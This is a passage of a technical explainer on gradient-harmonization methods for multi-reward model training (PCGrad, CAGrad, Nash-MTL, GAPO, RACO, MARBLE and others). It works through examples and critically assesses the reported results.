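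The effect appears even in a model with one parameter and two rewards. Suppose the gradient of reward 2 is always +1. The gradient of reward 1 is +1 on four mini-batches out of five and −9 on the fifth, so it averages −1. The true gradients, −1 and +1, cancel at equal weights, so the correct update is zero.

On four mini-batches out of five, however, both measured gradients are +1, so d is +1, and on the fifth they have opposite signs, so d is zero. The average step is +0.8, which steadily lowers reward 1. The plain average of the two gradients is +1 on four mini-batches and −4 on the fifth, so its steps correctly average zero.

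Scaling a noisy gradient to length 1 can bias its average. Suppose a gradient is +0.1 on nine mini-batches out of ten and −0.9 on the tenth. Its average is zero, but after scaling it is +1 nine times and −1 once, which averages +0.8. *Momentum Improves Normalized SGD* (2020) gives a similar example.

Fernando and colleagues tested the bias on a toy problem with two objectives, adding zero-mean random noise to the gradients. The minimum-norm method reached the set of Pareto-optimal solutions from all three starting points with exact gradients, but failed to reach it from some of them with noisy gradients.

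One remedy is to smooth the weights over time. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, in *On the Convergence of Stochastic Multi-Objective Gradient Manipulation and Beyond*, proposed this in 2022. If α_t are the weights that the solver finds on mini-batch t, the update uses

α̂_t = βα̂_{t−1} + (1 − β)α_t

With β = 0.9, the newest mini-batch contributes a tenth of the weights. *Mirror descent method for stochastic multi-objective optimization* (2024) explains that a β close to 1 reduces the correlation between the weights and the current gradients. *Safe and Balanced* (2024) applies the same smoothing to noisy policy gradients in reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues also smooth their weights.

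In the one-parameter example, suppose the solver keeps equal weights when the two gradients are identical. When the gradients are −9 and +1, it gives reward 1 a weight of 0.1. The weight on reward 1 averages 0.42. If smoothing keeps the weight near 0.42, the average step falls from 0.8 to about 0.16. Some bias remains because the correct weight is 0.5.

Smoothing doesn't correct the bias from scaling the gradients. With unit gradients, the weights in this example are already 0.5 on every mini-batch, so smoothing doesn't change them and the average step stays at 0.8. Applying these weights to the raw gradients would bring the average step to zero, but in general this loses the algorithm's protection. In the running example, weights of 0.5 on the raw g1 and g3 give d = (1.7, 0.4), whose inner product with g3 is −0.7. Smoothed weights can cause the same problem even without a change of scale,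 because they are no longer the exact solution for the current mini-batch.

Fernando and colleagues smooth the gradients instead. Their method, MoCo, keeps a running average of each reward's gradient and computes both the weights and the update from these averages. This requires storing one extra vector per reward, with one entry per trained parameter. Other methods use independent samples for the weights and the gradients, so that the noise in the weights is unrelated to the noise in the gradients they multiply.

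Larger mini-batches reduce the noise directly. *The stochastic multi-gradient algorithm for multi-objective optimization* (2019) proves convergence for convex problems if the bias stays within a set limit, and one way to keep it there is to enlarge the mini-batch as training proceeds. Fernando and colleagues warn that in reinforcement learning this requires sampling more and more rollouts, which may be infeasible.

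Chen compares these methods by how quickly they are guaranteed to approach a Pareto-stationary point. The measure is the squared length of the minimum-norm direction for the true gradients, which is zero at such a point. After T steps, the upper bounds shrink as follows:

| Remedy | Mini-batch size | Bound shrinks like | Steps needed for a tenfold smaller bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth the weights | Fixed | T^(−1/4) | 10,000 times as many |
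| Smooth the gradients | Fixed | T^(−1/2) | 100 times as many |
| Draw independent samples | Fixed | T^(−1/2) | 100 times as many |
| Enlarge the mini-batch steadily | Growing | 1/T, apart from a logarithm | about 10 times as many |

The method in the last row is less efficient than it looks. If its mini-batch grows in proportion to the number of steps taken, ten times as many steps require about 100 times as many rollouts, the same as for the two methods above it.

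It is also unclear how weight smoothing compares with the other methods. *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, reports that it converges faster, at the same rate as ordinary training on one objective, if the objectives and their gradients are bounded. All these rates are worst-case guarantees, so they don't show which method would train a given model fastest. Chen's analysis also assumes that every mini-batch comes from one fixed dataset, but in reinforcement learning the model generates its own rollouts, and their distribution changes with every update.

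## Choosing another rule when the rewards are not equals

Other rules built from the same per-reward gradients let the developer weight the rewards or rank them by priority, which the minimum-norm direction does not. With most of these rules, however, some updates can lower a less important reward.

### PCGrad: removing the conflicting part

PCGrad (projecting conflicting gradients) changes a gradient only where it opposes another one. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, developed it for networks that learn several tasks at once. On each mini-batch, the algorithm does the following for every reward k:

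1. Copy g_k into a new vector v_k and go through the other gradients in random order.
2. If v_k has a negative inner product with g_j, remove the part of v_k that lies along g_j: v_k ← v_k − (⟨v_k, g_j⟩/‖g_j‖²) g_j.
3. If the inner product is zero or positive, leave v_k as it is.

The update direction d is the sum of the adjusted vectors.

In the running example, with g1 = (4, 0), g2 = (0, 1) and g3 = (−0.6, 0.8), only rewards 1 and 3 conflict. Removing the part of g1 along g3 gives (2.56, 1.92), and removing the part of g3 along g1 gives (0, 0.8). Adding g2 gives d = (2.56, 3.72), which has alignments of 0.567, 0.824 and 0.319 with g1, g2 and g3. A weighted sum of the original gradients with weights of 1.15, 1 and 3.4 gives the same direction, so the projection mainly raises the weight on the short gradient g3.

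With two conflicting rewards, PCGrad follows the developer's weights in a simple way. Suppose the gradients are a and b, with cosine c, and the developer multiplies them by w_a and w_b before the projection. Each adjusted gradient is then at right angles to the other reward's gradient, so

⟨a, d⟩ = w_a ‖a‖² (1 − c²)

Doubling w_a doubles the first reward's gain and doesn't affect the second reward's gain. Neither reward falls.

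This protection doesn't extend to three or more rewards, because removing a gradient's component along a second gradient can bring back a conflict with a third. For example, suppose three gradients have pairwise cosines of −0.4 and one is four times as long as the other two. PCGrad's direction then opposes one of the short gradients whatever the random order, although other directions would improve all three rewards. The plain sum opposes both short gradients.

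Yu and colleagues attribute the harm to conflict combined with very unequal gradient lengths and high curvature. They don't regard conflict alone as harmful, since the plain sum is the right direction for improving the total with small steps. With high curvature, a large step improves the dominant task less, and harms the other more, than the gradients predict. For two tasks, they prove that one PCGrad step improves the total at least as much as an ordinary step if these conditions are strong enough and the step is large enough. The conditions are hard to meet. At a cosine of −0.6, as between rewards 1 and 3, one gradient must be more than five times as long as the other, but g1 is only four times as long as g3.

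In Yu and colleagues' experiments, PCGrad improved multi-task reinforcement learning by more than 30% in absolute terms. One policy learned several separate tasks, each with its own data. Fine-tuning usually applies all the rewards to the same rollouts, so the result may not carry over.

### CAGrad: staying near the weighted average

CAGrad (conflict-averse gradient descent) starts from the weighted average of the gradients, g0 = Σ w_k g_k, and looks for a better direction nearby. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning*, use equal weights but note that g0 can be the gradient of any objective the user specifies. The update direction is the solution of

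maximize min_k ⟨g_k, d⟩, subject to ‖d − g0‖ ≤ c‖g0‖

The developer chooses c, which is at least 0 and less than 1. With c = 0, the update is the weighted average. If c could grow far beyond this range, the update's direction would approach the minimum-norm direction.

Searching over all possible d would be impractical for a model with billions of parameters, but the problem reduces to finding K weights:

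1. Compute g0 from the developer's weights.
2. Among all weighted averages G_p = Σ p_k g_k, find the one that minimizes ⟨G_p, g0⟩ + c‖g0‖‖G_p‖. The table of inner products is enough for this.
3. Set d = g0 + c‖g0‖ G_p/‖G_p‖.

In the running example with equal weights, g0 is (1.133, 0.6). With c = 0.5, the correction uses only the gradient of reward 3, the reward with the smallest gain. The resulting update is d = (0.749, 1.113), and its alignments with the three reward gradients are 0.558, 0.830 and 0.329. With c below 0.156, the update would still conflict with reward 3.

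The value of c sets the largest possible angle between d and g0, which is 30° for c = 0.5 and 53° for c = 0.8. If a reward's gradient has a cosine below −c with g0, every allowed d lowers that reward. The weighted total is safer, because ⟨g0, d⟩ is always at least (1 − c)‖g0‖².

With exact gradients and c below 1, CAGrad converges to points where g0 is zero. Ordinary training on the weighted sum also settles only at such points. CAGrad can take a better route to such a point, or reach a better one, but the theory doesn't guarantee that it finds trade-offs the weighted sum misses.

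The path an optimizer takes can greatly affect where it ends up. Liu and colleagues ran several methods from five starting points on a toy problem with two objectives. Ordinary gradient descent got stuck from two of them, jumping between the walls of a steep valley. CAGrad, PCGrad and MGDA always reached the set of Pareto-optimal solutions. PCGrad and MGDA stopped where they first reached this set, while CAGrad continued to the point with the best average of the two objectives.

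### Nash-MTL: treating the update as a bargain

Navon, Shamsian and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game*, model the choice of d as a negotiation with one player per task. In bargaining theory, the disagreement point is what each player receives if the negotiation fails, as *Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* (2025) explains. Here it is a gain of zero, because the parameters stay where they are. Player k's payoff is the first-order gain ⟨g_k, d⟩, and the Nash bargaining solution maximizes the product of the payoffs over all directions of limited length. This is the same as maximizing

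Σ_k log ⟨g_k, d⟩

Up to scale, the solution is d = Σ α_k g_k, where the weights satisfy α_k ⟨g_k, d⟩ = 1 for every reward k. The logarithm of a gain goes to negative infinity as the gain approaches zero, so d raises every reward whenever some direction can.

In Nash-MTL, gradient length has no effect on the result, because doubling g_k halves its weight α_k. The minimum-norm direction has this property only if the gradients are first scaled to unit length. With unit gradients, it maximizes the smallest cosine between the update and any reward's gradient, whereas Nash-MTL accepts a percentage loss in one reward's gain if the percentage gains in the others add up to more.

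The table compares the rules on the running example. The last column gives the first-order gain in the total of the three rewards when each rule's step has the same length as the plain-sum step with η = 0.01.

| Rule | Direction d | Alignments | Gain in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (3.4, 1.8) | 0.884, 0.468, −0.156 | 0.148 |
| PCGrad | (2.56, 3.72) | 0.567, 0.824, 0.319 | 0.131 |
| CAGrad, c = 0.5 | (0.749, 1.113) | 0.558, 0.830, 0.329 | 0.130 |
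| Minimum norm, unit gradients | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.447, 0.894, 0.447 | 0.120 |
| Nash-MTL | (0.705, 1.582) | 0.407, 0.913, 0.486 | 0.116 |

A developer can give some rewards more weight in the bargain and still protect the others. *Auxiliary Learning as an Asymmetric Bargaining Game* (2023) uses a weighted version that maximizes Σ p_k log ⟨g_k, d⟩, where the weights p_k are positive and sum to 1. With 60% of the weight on reward 1 and 20% on each of the others, the alignments become 0.593, 0.805 and 0.288. All three rewards still rise, though reward 1 rises more than it would with equal weights and the other two rise less.

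Navon and colleagues report state-of-the-art results on several multi-task benchmarks, and Lu and Jiang have since tested the method on language models.

### GAPO: rescaled gradients for helpfulness and harmlessness

*Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adapts the minimum-norm direction to language models. Its method, GAPO, divides each gradient by ‖g_k‖^p and then finds the shortest weighted average of the results. The gain in each reward with positive weight is then proportional to ‖g_k‖^p, so p = 0 gives equal gains and p = 1 gives equal cosines. With p = 2, the rewards with the longest gradients get the highest cosines. In the running example, p = 2 gives alignments of 0.685, 0.728 and 0.171.

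Li and colleagues assume that a long gradient means more room for improvement. This is plausible when a model has almost mastered one reward, but a gradient can also be long because the reward is noisy.

P-GAPO, the preference-weighted version, replaces the solver with a weighted sum of unit gradients, d = Σ λ_k g_k/‖g_k‖, so it loses the guarantee. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the update lowers the less important reward whenever the cosine between the two gradients is below −0.25.

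Li and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B with PPO and scored its answers to test prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF with the same reward models that they had used in training:

| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Harmless answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69.2% |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 38.9% |
| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99.5% |
| Safe RLHF (constraint) | 5.02 | 1.83 | 68.4% |
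| Fast RL (adaptive reward weights) | 6.93 | 6.08 | 79.8% |
| MGDA, raw gradients | 7.34 | 5.94 | 79.6% |
| GAPO, p = 1 | 7.48 | 7.92 | 83.8% |
| GAPO, p = 2 | 7.67 | 6.81 | 82.2% |

GAPO improved on MGDA for both rewards, which supports rescaling the gradients. With two rewards and p = 1, the minimum-norm direction is the average of the unit gradients, so this result doesn't show that the solver helps. The comparison also lacks a run with fixed, equal weights on the rewards.

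It is not entirely clear which update produced these numbers, because the weights multiply the rescaled gradients in the method's definition but the original losses in the appendix on implementation. For p = 1 both weights are 1/2, so the appendix's update would be an ordinary equal-weight sum of the raw gradients. Li and colleagues also compute the weights from the last layer's gradients to save memory, so the guarantee doesn't cover the rest of the network.

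In tests at four settings, P-GAPO mostly did better than a weighted sum of rewards when the weights were 0.4 and 0.6, but the weighted sum did slightly better when they were 0.2 and 0.8. A developer with a strong preference for one reward may therefore gain nothing from P-GAPO.

### RACO: limiting the correction by the stated weights

Chen and colleagues propose RACO, which applies CAGrad to pairs of responses, with no reward model or rollouts. In each pair, one response is labeled as better for each objective. Each objective has its own direct preference optimization (DPO) loss, and so its own gradient. Minimizing this loss raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one, with a frozen reference model as the baseline.

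Chen and colleagues found that ordinary CAGrad could overcorrect. With user weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the correction often gave heavy weight to the less important objective and pulled the model away from the trade-off the user had asked for. They expected noise in the large parameter space to make this worse. They therefore cap each correction weight at the user's weight for that objective, p̃_k = min(p_k, w_k), before computing the correction's direction.

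For example, suppose CAGrad's correction weights are 0.3 and 0.7 and the user's weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The cap lowers the correction weights to 0.3 and 0.2, so the less important objective's share of the correction falls from 70% to 40%. But the algorithm then rescales the correction to its full length, c‖g0‖. If the correction weights are 0 and 1, the cap lowers them to 0 and 0.2, and rescaling restores the original correction exactly. As written, the cap therefore has no effect when the correction uses only one objective's gradient, which is where overcorrection would be strongest.

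Chen and colleagues prove that any point to which training converges is a stationary point of the weighted loss and therefore Pareto-stationary, because the weighted gradients sum to zero there. The same holds for ordinary training on the weighted loss. The convergence bound contains the factor 1/(1 − c²), which is 1 for the plain weighted sum, 1.19 for c = 0.4 and 2.78 for c = 0.8, so the theorem gives no reason to expect faster progress than with a weighted sum.

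A second theorem shows that, for two objectives, the cap never weakens the guaranteed one-step improvement in the weighted loss compared with uncapped CAGrad. Both proofs assume exact gradients, although the experiments used mini-batches.

The experiments are more encouraging than the theory. One task was to summarize Reddit posts, with quality and conciseness as the objectives. In 60% of the 92,858 training pairs, the higher-quality summary was the less concise one. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Llama3.1-8B with five weight settings and compared RACO with a weighted sum of the DPO losses and with AMoPO, which adapts the weights. RACO had the best set of trade-offs on both models. On Llama with a weight of 0.8 on quality, all three methods improved quality, but only RACO also improved conciseness. Removing the cap made the results worse, mainly at weights of 0.8 and 0.2.

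The results for helpfulness and harmlessness are more mixed. With GPT-5.1 as the judge, RACO's win rates against the two baselines on four models ranged from 43% to 79%, and at least six of the 24 were below 50%. Chen and colleagues point out that the judge put harmlessness first, while RACO tended to give up a little harmlessness for a larger gain in helpfulness. They also used different values of c for different groups of models, from 0.4 to 0.8, so a developer will probably need to tune it.

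### Giving some rewards priority

Weights express how much one reward is worth in terms of another. Sometimes a developer knows only which reward should take priority when two conflict. Engineers have long built this kind of priority into robot controllers, which move a robot toward a secondary goal, such as a relaxed arm position, only through movements that don't disturb the main goal, such as balance.

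*Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (Munn, Tidd and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to PPO. Its method, GCR-PPO, divides the rewards into task rewards, such as reaching a target speed, and regularizers, such as penalties on joint forces. If a regularizer's gradient conflicts with a task gradient, the algorithm projects only the regularizer's gradient. It handles conflicts within either group with standard PCGrad.

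With one task reward and one regularizer, the task reward gains as much as it would without the regularizer, but the regularizer may lose more than under a plain sum. Suppose reward 3 in the running example is a regularizer and the others are task rewards. The projection removes the part of g3 that opposes g1, leaving an adjusted g3 of (0, 0.8). The update d is then (4, 1.8), and its alignment with the original g3 is −0.219, compared with −0.156 under the plain sum.

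Munn and colleagues compared GCR-PPO, which uses a conflict rule, with ordinary PPO on 13 simulated robot tasks, with ten seeds each. GCR-PPO earned a higher total reward on ten of the tasks, even though ordinary PPO maximizes that weighted sum directly. The average gain across all 13 tasks was 4.6%. Four of the improvements and one of the declines were statistically significant. The gain tended to be larger on tasks with more conflicting pairs of gradients, with a rank correlation of 0.74.

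They also tested two harder tasks with extra objectives. An ablation without priorities shows where the order mattered:

| Average change compared with PPO | With priority | Without priority |
|---|---|---|
| 13 standard tasks | +4.6% | +4.8% |
| Humanoid running | +79.7% | +30.5% |
| Full-body throwing | +2.6% | −65.0% |

The priority rule made a large difference on the two new tasks but no real difference on the standard ones. Humanoid running also accounts for more than half of the 9.5% average improvement that Munn and colleagues report over all 15 tasks. Training took up to 54% longer.

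For a language model, the secondary reward may be the one that developers can compromise on, while the basic requirements are correctness or safety. Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Better Spur Should Start From Each Objective*, set the priorities accordingly. Their model picks out technical terms from product pages in an online shop and explains them. Accuracy and completeness are base requirements, while clicks, likes and the discovery of new terms are preferences. The method, MMPO, works as follows:

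1. Scale the gradient with the highest priority to length 1 and call it u_1.
2. Go through the other gradients in order of priority. Remove the parts that lie along the earlier directions, scale the rest to length 1 and call it u_k.
3. Compute the coordinates of the ordinary weighted sum along these directions, c_k = ⟨u_k, Σ w_j g_j⟩.
4. Clamp each c_k to a range taken from reference gradients, and set d = Σ c_k u_k.

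The reference gradients come from prompts with added instructions, such as a word limit. Mao and colleagues treat these gradients as examples of updates that respect the base requirements.

Without the clamp, the method as written changes nothing, because the components along the directions u_i add up to the original weighted sum. If reward 3 has priority in the running example, u_1 is (−0.6, 0.8) and u_2 is (0.8, 0.6). The plain sum (3.4, 1.8) has coordinates −0.6 and 3.8 along them, and −0.6u_1 + 3.8u_2 is (3.4, 1.8) again. With a reference range of 0.2 to 1 for the first coordinate, the clamp raises −0.6 to 0.2, and the update no longer opposes reward 3. A range that includes negative values would allow the base requirement to fall.

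The ablation fits this reading. Completeness was 59.6% with GRPO, 63.6% with the projection alone, 90.2% with the clamp alone and 93.4% with both. Accuracy fell from 62.5% to 61.2% with the projection alone. In the main comparison on Qwen3-8B, MMPO beat GDPO in completeness by 6.5% and GRPO by 10.5%. That puts GRPO's completeness at about 84%, well above the 59.6% in the ablation, and Mao and colleagues don't explain the difference.

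On a public test of tool calling, the same model made 67.8% of its calls correctly when trained with MMPO and 67.0% when trained with either GRPO or GDPO. On a smaller distilled model, MMPO had a much larger lead over GDPO, 43.6% to 33.3%. That lead is little evidence about the update rule, because the GDPO model had exactly the same scores as the untrained one and so had apparently learned nothing.

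### When a reward doesn't deserve protection

Protecting every reward equally makes sense only if each one measures something the developer wants. The clarity and readability rewards described earlier can be high for a wrong answer or an untranslated sentence. A rule that opposes no reward will avoid lowering these scores, even when doing so would improve the output.

Protecting a faulty reward also slows improvement on the sound ones. If reward 3 in the running example is faulty and the developer drops it, the minimum-norm direction for the other two unit gradients has an alignment of 0.707 with each. Keeping reward 3 lowers the alignment with reward 1 to 0.447, so a step of the same length raises reward 1 by 37% less.

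Even a reward that scores outputs at random has this effect. Its gradient is noise, usually almost at right angles to the others. If the algorithm scales this gradient to length 1 and combines it with the gradient of one sound reward, d lies halfway between them, and the sound reward gains 29% less per step. A noisy reward can also dominate a weighted sum of the raw rewards, but in that case the developer can lower its weight.

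Lowering a faulty reward's weight works less well in CAGrad. The weights affect g0, but the rule still maximizes the smallest gain over all the rewards, including any with a weight of zero. The developer therefore also has to remove the faulty reward from that minimum. RACO's cap does this automatically when the weight is exactly zero, but at a weight of 0.01, a strongly conflicting objective can still determine the whole correction.

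Equal protection is still reasonable when the rewards are sound and nobody knows how to trade them off. The developers of an image generator, for example, may not know how much legible text matters compared with general quality. A rule that prevents either reward from falling is a cautious default, and it may avoid a long search for weights. Before using such a rule, a developer should check each reward against human judgments, especially on the highest-scoring outputs, where exploitation is most likely to show.

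### Objective or constraint

A safety requirement often differs from the other rewards because it has a threshold. Falling short of it may be unacceptable however helpful the model becomes, while going far beyond it may bring little benefit. The developer can express this as a constraint by maximizing J subject to C ≤ b, where J is the average helpfulness reward, C is the average harm score of the model's outputs, and b is the highest acceptable value of C.

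Safe RLHF, one of the baselines in Li and colleagues' experiments, handles the constraint with a Lagrange multiplier λ, a weight that adjusts itself during training. In simplified form, the update direction and the new multiplier are

d = ∇J − λ∇C

λ ← max(0, λ + η_λ(C − b))

If the cost is above the limit, λ grows until safety dominates the update. If the cost is below the limit, λ shrinks towards zero and the model trains mainly for helpfulness. A single update can therefore make the model less safe, and by design, training can raise the cost up to the limit.

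This helps if the model is already safer than it needs to be. The model that Li and colleagues trained only for harmlessness refused to answer most prompts, and a rule that never lowered harmlessness could not have traded some of it for helpfulness. A constraint also makes the model less likely to exploit an imperfect safety score, because training stops pushing the score up once the model meets the limit.

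But the limit has to match what the developer needs. In Li and colleagues' results, Safe RLHF barely changed the share of harmless answers, which went from 69.2% before training to 68.4% after. They suspect that the original model already nearly satisfied the constraint, so the weight on safety fell quickly. Their figures support this, since the original model's average harmlessness score of 1.78 corresponds to a cost of −1.78, already below the limit of 0, even though about 31% of its answers were harmful. Limiting the average cost let many harmless answers offset the harmful ones. A limit on the share of harmful answers would have kept the weight on safety from falling so quickly.

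Treating safety as one of several objectives works better when no acceptable level is known, or when further improvement is always valuable. But a harmonized direction only prevents safety from falling on the current mini-batch, to first order, so a model with 31% harmful answers may never reach 1%. Neither approach guarantees anything about an individual answer, so a strict prohibition also needs safeguards outside the training objective, such as an output filter.

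A developer can combine the two approaches by treating safety as a constraint and using a harmonized direction for the remaining rewards, or by withholding the other rewards from every rollout that breaks a hard rule.

### The rules side by side

The guarantees in the table hold for small steps and for the measured gradients. "Raises every reward" applies only when some direction can raise them all.

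| Rule | What it needs | What it guarantees | Whose preference it follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum norm, unit gradients (GAPO with p = 1) | One gradient per reward | Raises every reward and gives the highest possible worst-reward alignment | Nobody's; all rewards get equal protection |
| Nash-MTL | One gradient per reward | Raises every reward | Equal weights, or the developer's in the weighted version |
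| P-GAPO | Gradients and weights | Can oppose a reward | The developer's weights, whatever the gradients' lengths |
| PCGrad | Gradients, with optional weights | Opposes neither of two rewards; can oppose one of three or more | The developer's weights, mixed with the gradients' lengths |
| CAGrad | Gradients, weights and c | Raises the weighted total; can oppose a single reward | The developer's weights, within the limit set by c |
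| RACO | Labelled pairs for each objective, weights and c | The same as CAGrad | The user's weights and the labels |
| GCR-PPO | Gradients and a division into task rewards and regularizers | With one of each, the regularizer doesn't slow the task | The developer's order of priority |
| MMPO | Gradients, an order of priority and reference prompts | Protects the top reward only if its reference range is positive | The developer's order and the choice of reference prompts |
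| Constraint with a multiplier | A reward, a cost and a limit | Nothing for a single step; the weight on the cost grows while the cost is above the limit | Whoever sets the limit |

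## Running harmonization at the cost of ordinary training

Computing a harmonized direction takes one backward pass per reward, which nearly doubles the training time of an image generator with five rewards. MARBLE, Zhao and colleagues' method for such generators, avoids most of this extra time by computing new weights only on every tenth step and reusing them in between. Reusing the weights depends on a property of MARBLE's loss and weakens the protection that the minimum-norm direction gives each reward.

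### One full training step

On a step that computes new weights, MARBLE does the following:

1. Generate images for a batch of prompts and score every image with all K rewards.
2. For each reward, subtract the running mean for the prompt and divide by the running standard deviation. Each image now has K separate advantages.
3. Build one loss from each set of advantages and run K backward passes, which give g_1 to g_K.
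4. Divide each gradient by its length, find the minimum-norm weights α_k and set d = Σ α_k g_k/‖g_k‖.
5. Multiply d by the average length of the raw gradients.
6. Run one more backward pass for the KL penalty, subtract a multiple of its gradient from d and pass the result to the optimizer.

Without step 5, d could never be longer than 1, regardless of the raw gradients' lengths, and the balance between the rewards and the KL penalty would shift. In the running example, the average length is 2, so step 5 changes (0.2, 0.4) to (0.4, 0.8).

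If the solver treated the KL penalty as an extra objective, it would protect the penalty as it does the rewards and avoid any step that moved the model further from the reference model.

A full step therefore takes K + 1 backward passes, or six with five rewards.

### Replacing K backward passes with one

MARBLE uses the loss that Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionNFT*, designed for image generators. The program adds noise to each finished image, and the model predicts the velocity, which is the direction from the image towards the noise. Let v be the correct velocity, v_θ the model's prediction and v_old the prediction of the older copy that generated the images. With a positive constant b, the program forms two mixtures:

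v⁺ = (1 − b)v_old + b v_θ

v⁻ = (1 + b)v_old − b v_θ

The loss for one image is

ℓ = r L⁺ + (1 − r) L⁻, where L⁺ = ‖v⁺ − v‖² and L⁻ = ‖v⁻ − v‖²

The number r is higher for better images. MARBLE computes it from the advantage A as r = 1/2 + A/(2A_max) and clips the result to between 0 and 1.

L⁺ and L⁻ don't depend on the advantage. For any weights α_k that sum to 1, the weighted average of the K loss gradients is therefore

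Σ α_k ∇ℓ_k = (Σ α_k r_k) ∇L⁺ + (1 − Σ α_k r_k) ∇L⁻

The formula for r also gives

Σ α_k r_k = 1/2 + Ā/(2A_max), where Ā = Σ α_k A_k

This is the r for the averaged advantage Ā, so one backward pass on Ā gives the same gradient as running K separate passes and averaging the results.

Writing out the gradient shows why the weights must sum to 1. If J is the matrix of derivatives of v_θ with respect to the parameters, then

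∇ℓ = 2b Jᵀ[(A/A_max)(v_old − v) + b(v_θ − v_old)]

Only the first term contains the advantage. The second pulls the model back towards its older copy, and the combined loss includes it exactly once when the weights sum to 1. The weights from PCGrad or Nash-MTL usually have a different sum, W. A developer can still use the shortcut by dividing these weights by W, averaging the advantages with the rescaled weights, and multiplying the loss by W.

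The proof fails for any image whose r reaches the cutoff. Zhao and colleagues set A_max to 5 and never saw this happen. With ordinary group normalization, it couldn't happen in groups of up to 25 images, because no advantage in a group of n can exceed √(n − 1). But Zheng and colleagues let the developer choose the scale and suggest the reward's overall standard deviation as one option. If A_max were one standard deviation, about a third of normally distributed advantages would reach the cutoff.

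### What the shortcut saves

MARBLE runs the full procedure once every N = 10 steps. On the nine steps in between, it averages the advantages with the stored weights and runs one backward pass. Ten steps then take (K + 1) + (N − 1) = K + N backward passes, so the average per step is

(K + N)/N = (5 + 10)/10 = 1.5

Zhao and colleagues measured the speed and the memory per GPU on eight H200 GPUs:

| Training | Backward passes per step | Relative speed | Memory |
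|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of rewards | 1 | 1.00 | 59 GB |
| New weights on every step | 6 | 0.56 | 67 GB |
| New weights on every tenth step | 1.5 | 0.97 | 67 GB |

The speed falls much less than in proportion to the number of passes, because generating and scoring the images takes the same time under every method. Computing new weights makes a step 79% longer, so doing it on a tenth of the steps should add about 8% to training time and give a speed of 0.93. The reported speed is slightly higher, at 0.97, and Zhao and colleagues don't explain the difference.

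Memory use is 1.14 times the baseline with or without the shortcut, because the steps that compute new weights still have to hold all K gradients. The increase is small partly because Zhao and colleagues train only LoRA adapters, small matrices added to a frozen model. Storing five gradients for all the parameters of an eight-billion-parameter model would take 80 GB at two bytes per number.

### Smoothing the weights

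Reusing weights makes a bad estimate more harmful. Early in training, for example, a batch may contain no image with the right objects in the right places. Every image then has the same score for object correctness and an advantage of about zero, so that reward's gradient contains only the pull towards the older copy. All the other gradients contain the same pull, so the solver can give this reward a weight of zero, as it did for reward 2 in the running example. Without smoothing, the reward then has no influence for the next nine steps, even if those batches contain useful images. This fault appears in a training log as a weight that drops to zero and stays there for exactly N steps.

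MARBLE therefore smooths the weights, as described earlier, with a decay of 0.7 each time it computes new ones. A reward with a smoothed weight of 0.25 keeps a weight of 0.175 after one batch in which the solver gives it zero weight. If the solver's estimates were independent of each other, a decay of 0.7 would reduce their standard deviation to 42% of the original, compared with 90% for a decay of 0.1 and 23% for 0.9.

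Zhao and colleagues tested three intervals and five decays. The table shows the five training rewards, including HPSv2, a learned score of human preference:

| Interval, decay | Object correctness | Text legibility | PickScore | CLIPScore | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N = 10, 0.7 (default) | 0.94 | 0.96 | 22.83 | 0.286 | 0.355 |
| N = 5, 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 22.51 | 0.280 | 0.350 |
| N = 20, 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 21.97 | 0.277 | 0.332 |
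| N = 10, 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 21.52 | 0.261 | 0.292 |
| N = 10, 0.3 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 21.76 | 0.266 | 0.312 |
| N = 10, 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 22.02 | 0.276 | 0.340 |
| N = 10, 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 22.14 | 0.272 | 0.342 |

The decay matters more than the interval over the ranges Zhao and colleagues tested. With a decay of 0.1, text legibility falls from 0.96 to 0.80, and they report unstable training curves. The gap between N = 5 and N = 10 may be no more than variation between runs. MARBLE with the default decay has a PickScore of 22.83 here but 22.62 in a separate comparison. They chose the defaults using the same scores they report as the method's main result, which makes that result look slightly better than it would in a fresh test.

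Changing N also changes how quickly the weights adapt, because smoothing happens only when the solver runs. With a decay of 0.7, an old weight loses half its influence in about 19 steps if N is 10 and 39 steps if N is 20. The lower scores for N = 20 could therefore come from outdated weights or from slower smoothing. A run with N = 20 and a decay of 0.49 would distinguish between these causes, since it smooths at the same rate per step as the default.

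### What the shortcut gives up

On nine steps out of ten, MARBLE's update is a weighted sum of separately normalized advantages, with weights that change slowly. These steps are not guaranteed to raise every reward, because the weights come from earlier mini-batches and multiply the raw gradients, whereas the solver computed the weights for gradients of unit length.

Unequal gradient lengths alone can undo the protection. In the running example, applying the solver's weights of 0.5, 0 and 0.5 to the raw gradients gives a direction that opposes reward 3. Its alignment with g3 is −0.40, worse than the plain sum's −0.156, because the plain sum also includes g2.

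Zhao and colleagues accept this mismatch because measuring the current lengths would require the K backward passes again. A developer could save the lengths from the last full step, divide each weight by its gradient's saved length and rescale the weights to sum to 1. In the running example, this gives weights of 0.2, 0 and 0.8 and d = (0.32, 0.64), which has the same direction as (0.2, 0.4). This correction adds almost no computation, but it would fail if a gradient's length changed a lot within ten steps. Zhao and colleagues don't test it.

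The 0% conflict rate they measured applies only to the fully harmonized direction, not to the steps with stored weights. Yet when they solved for new weights on every step, all five training rewards ended lower than with the shortcut, and visual artifacts appeared late in training even while the average rewards were still rising. They attribute this to fluctuation in weights estimated from single mini-batches.

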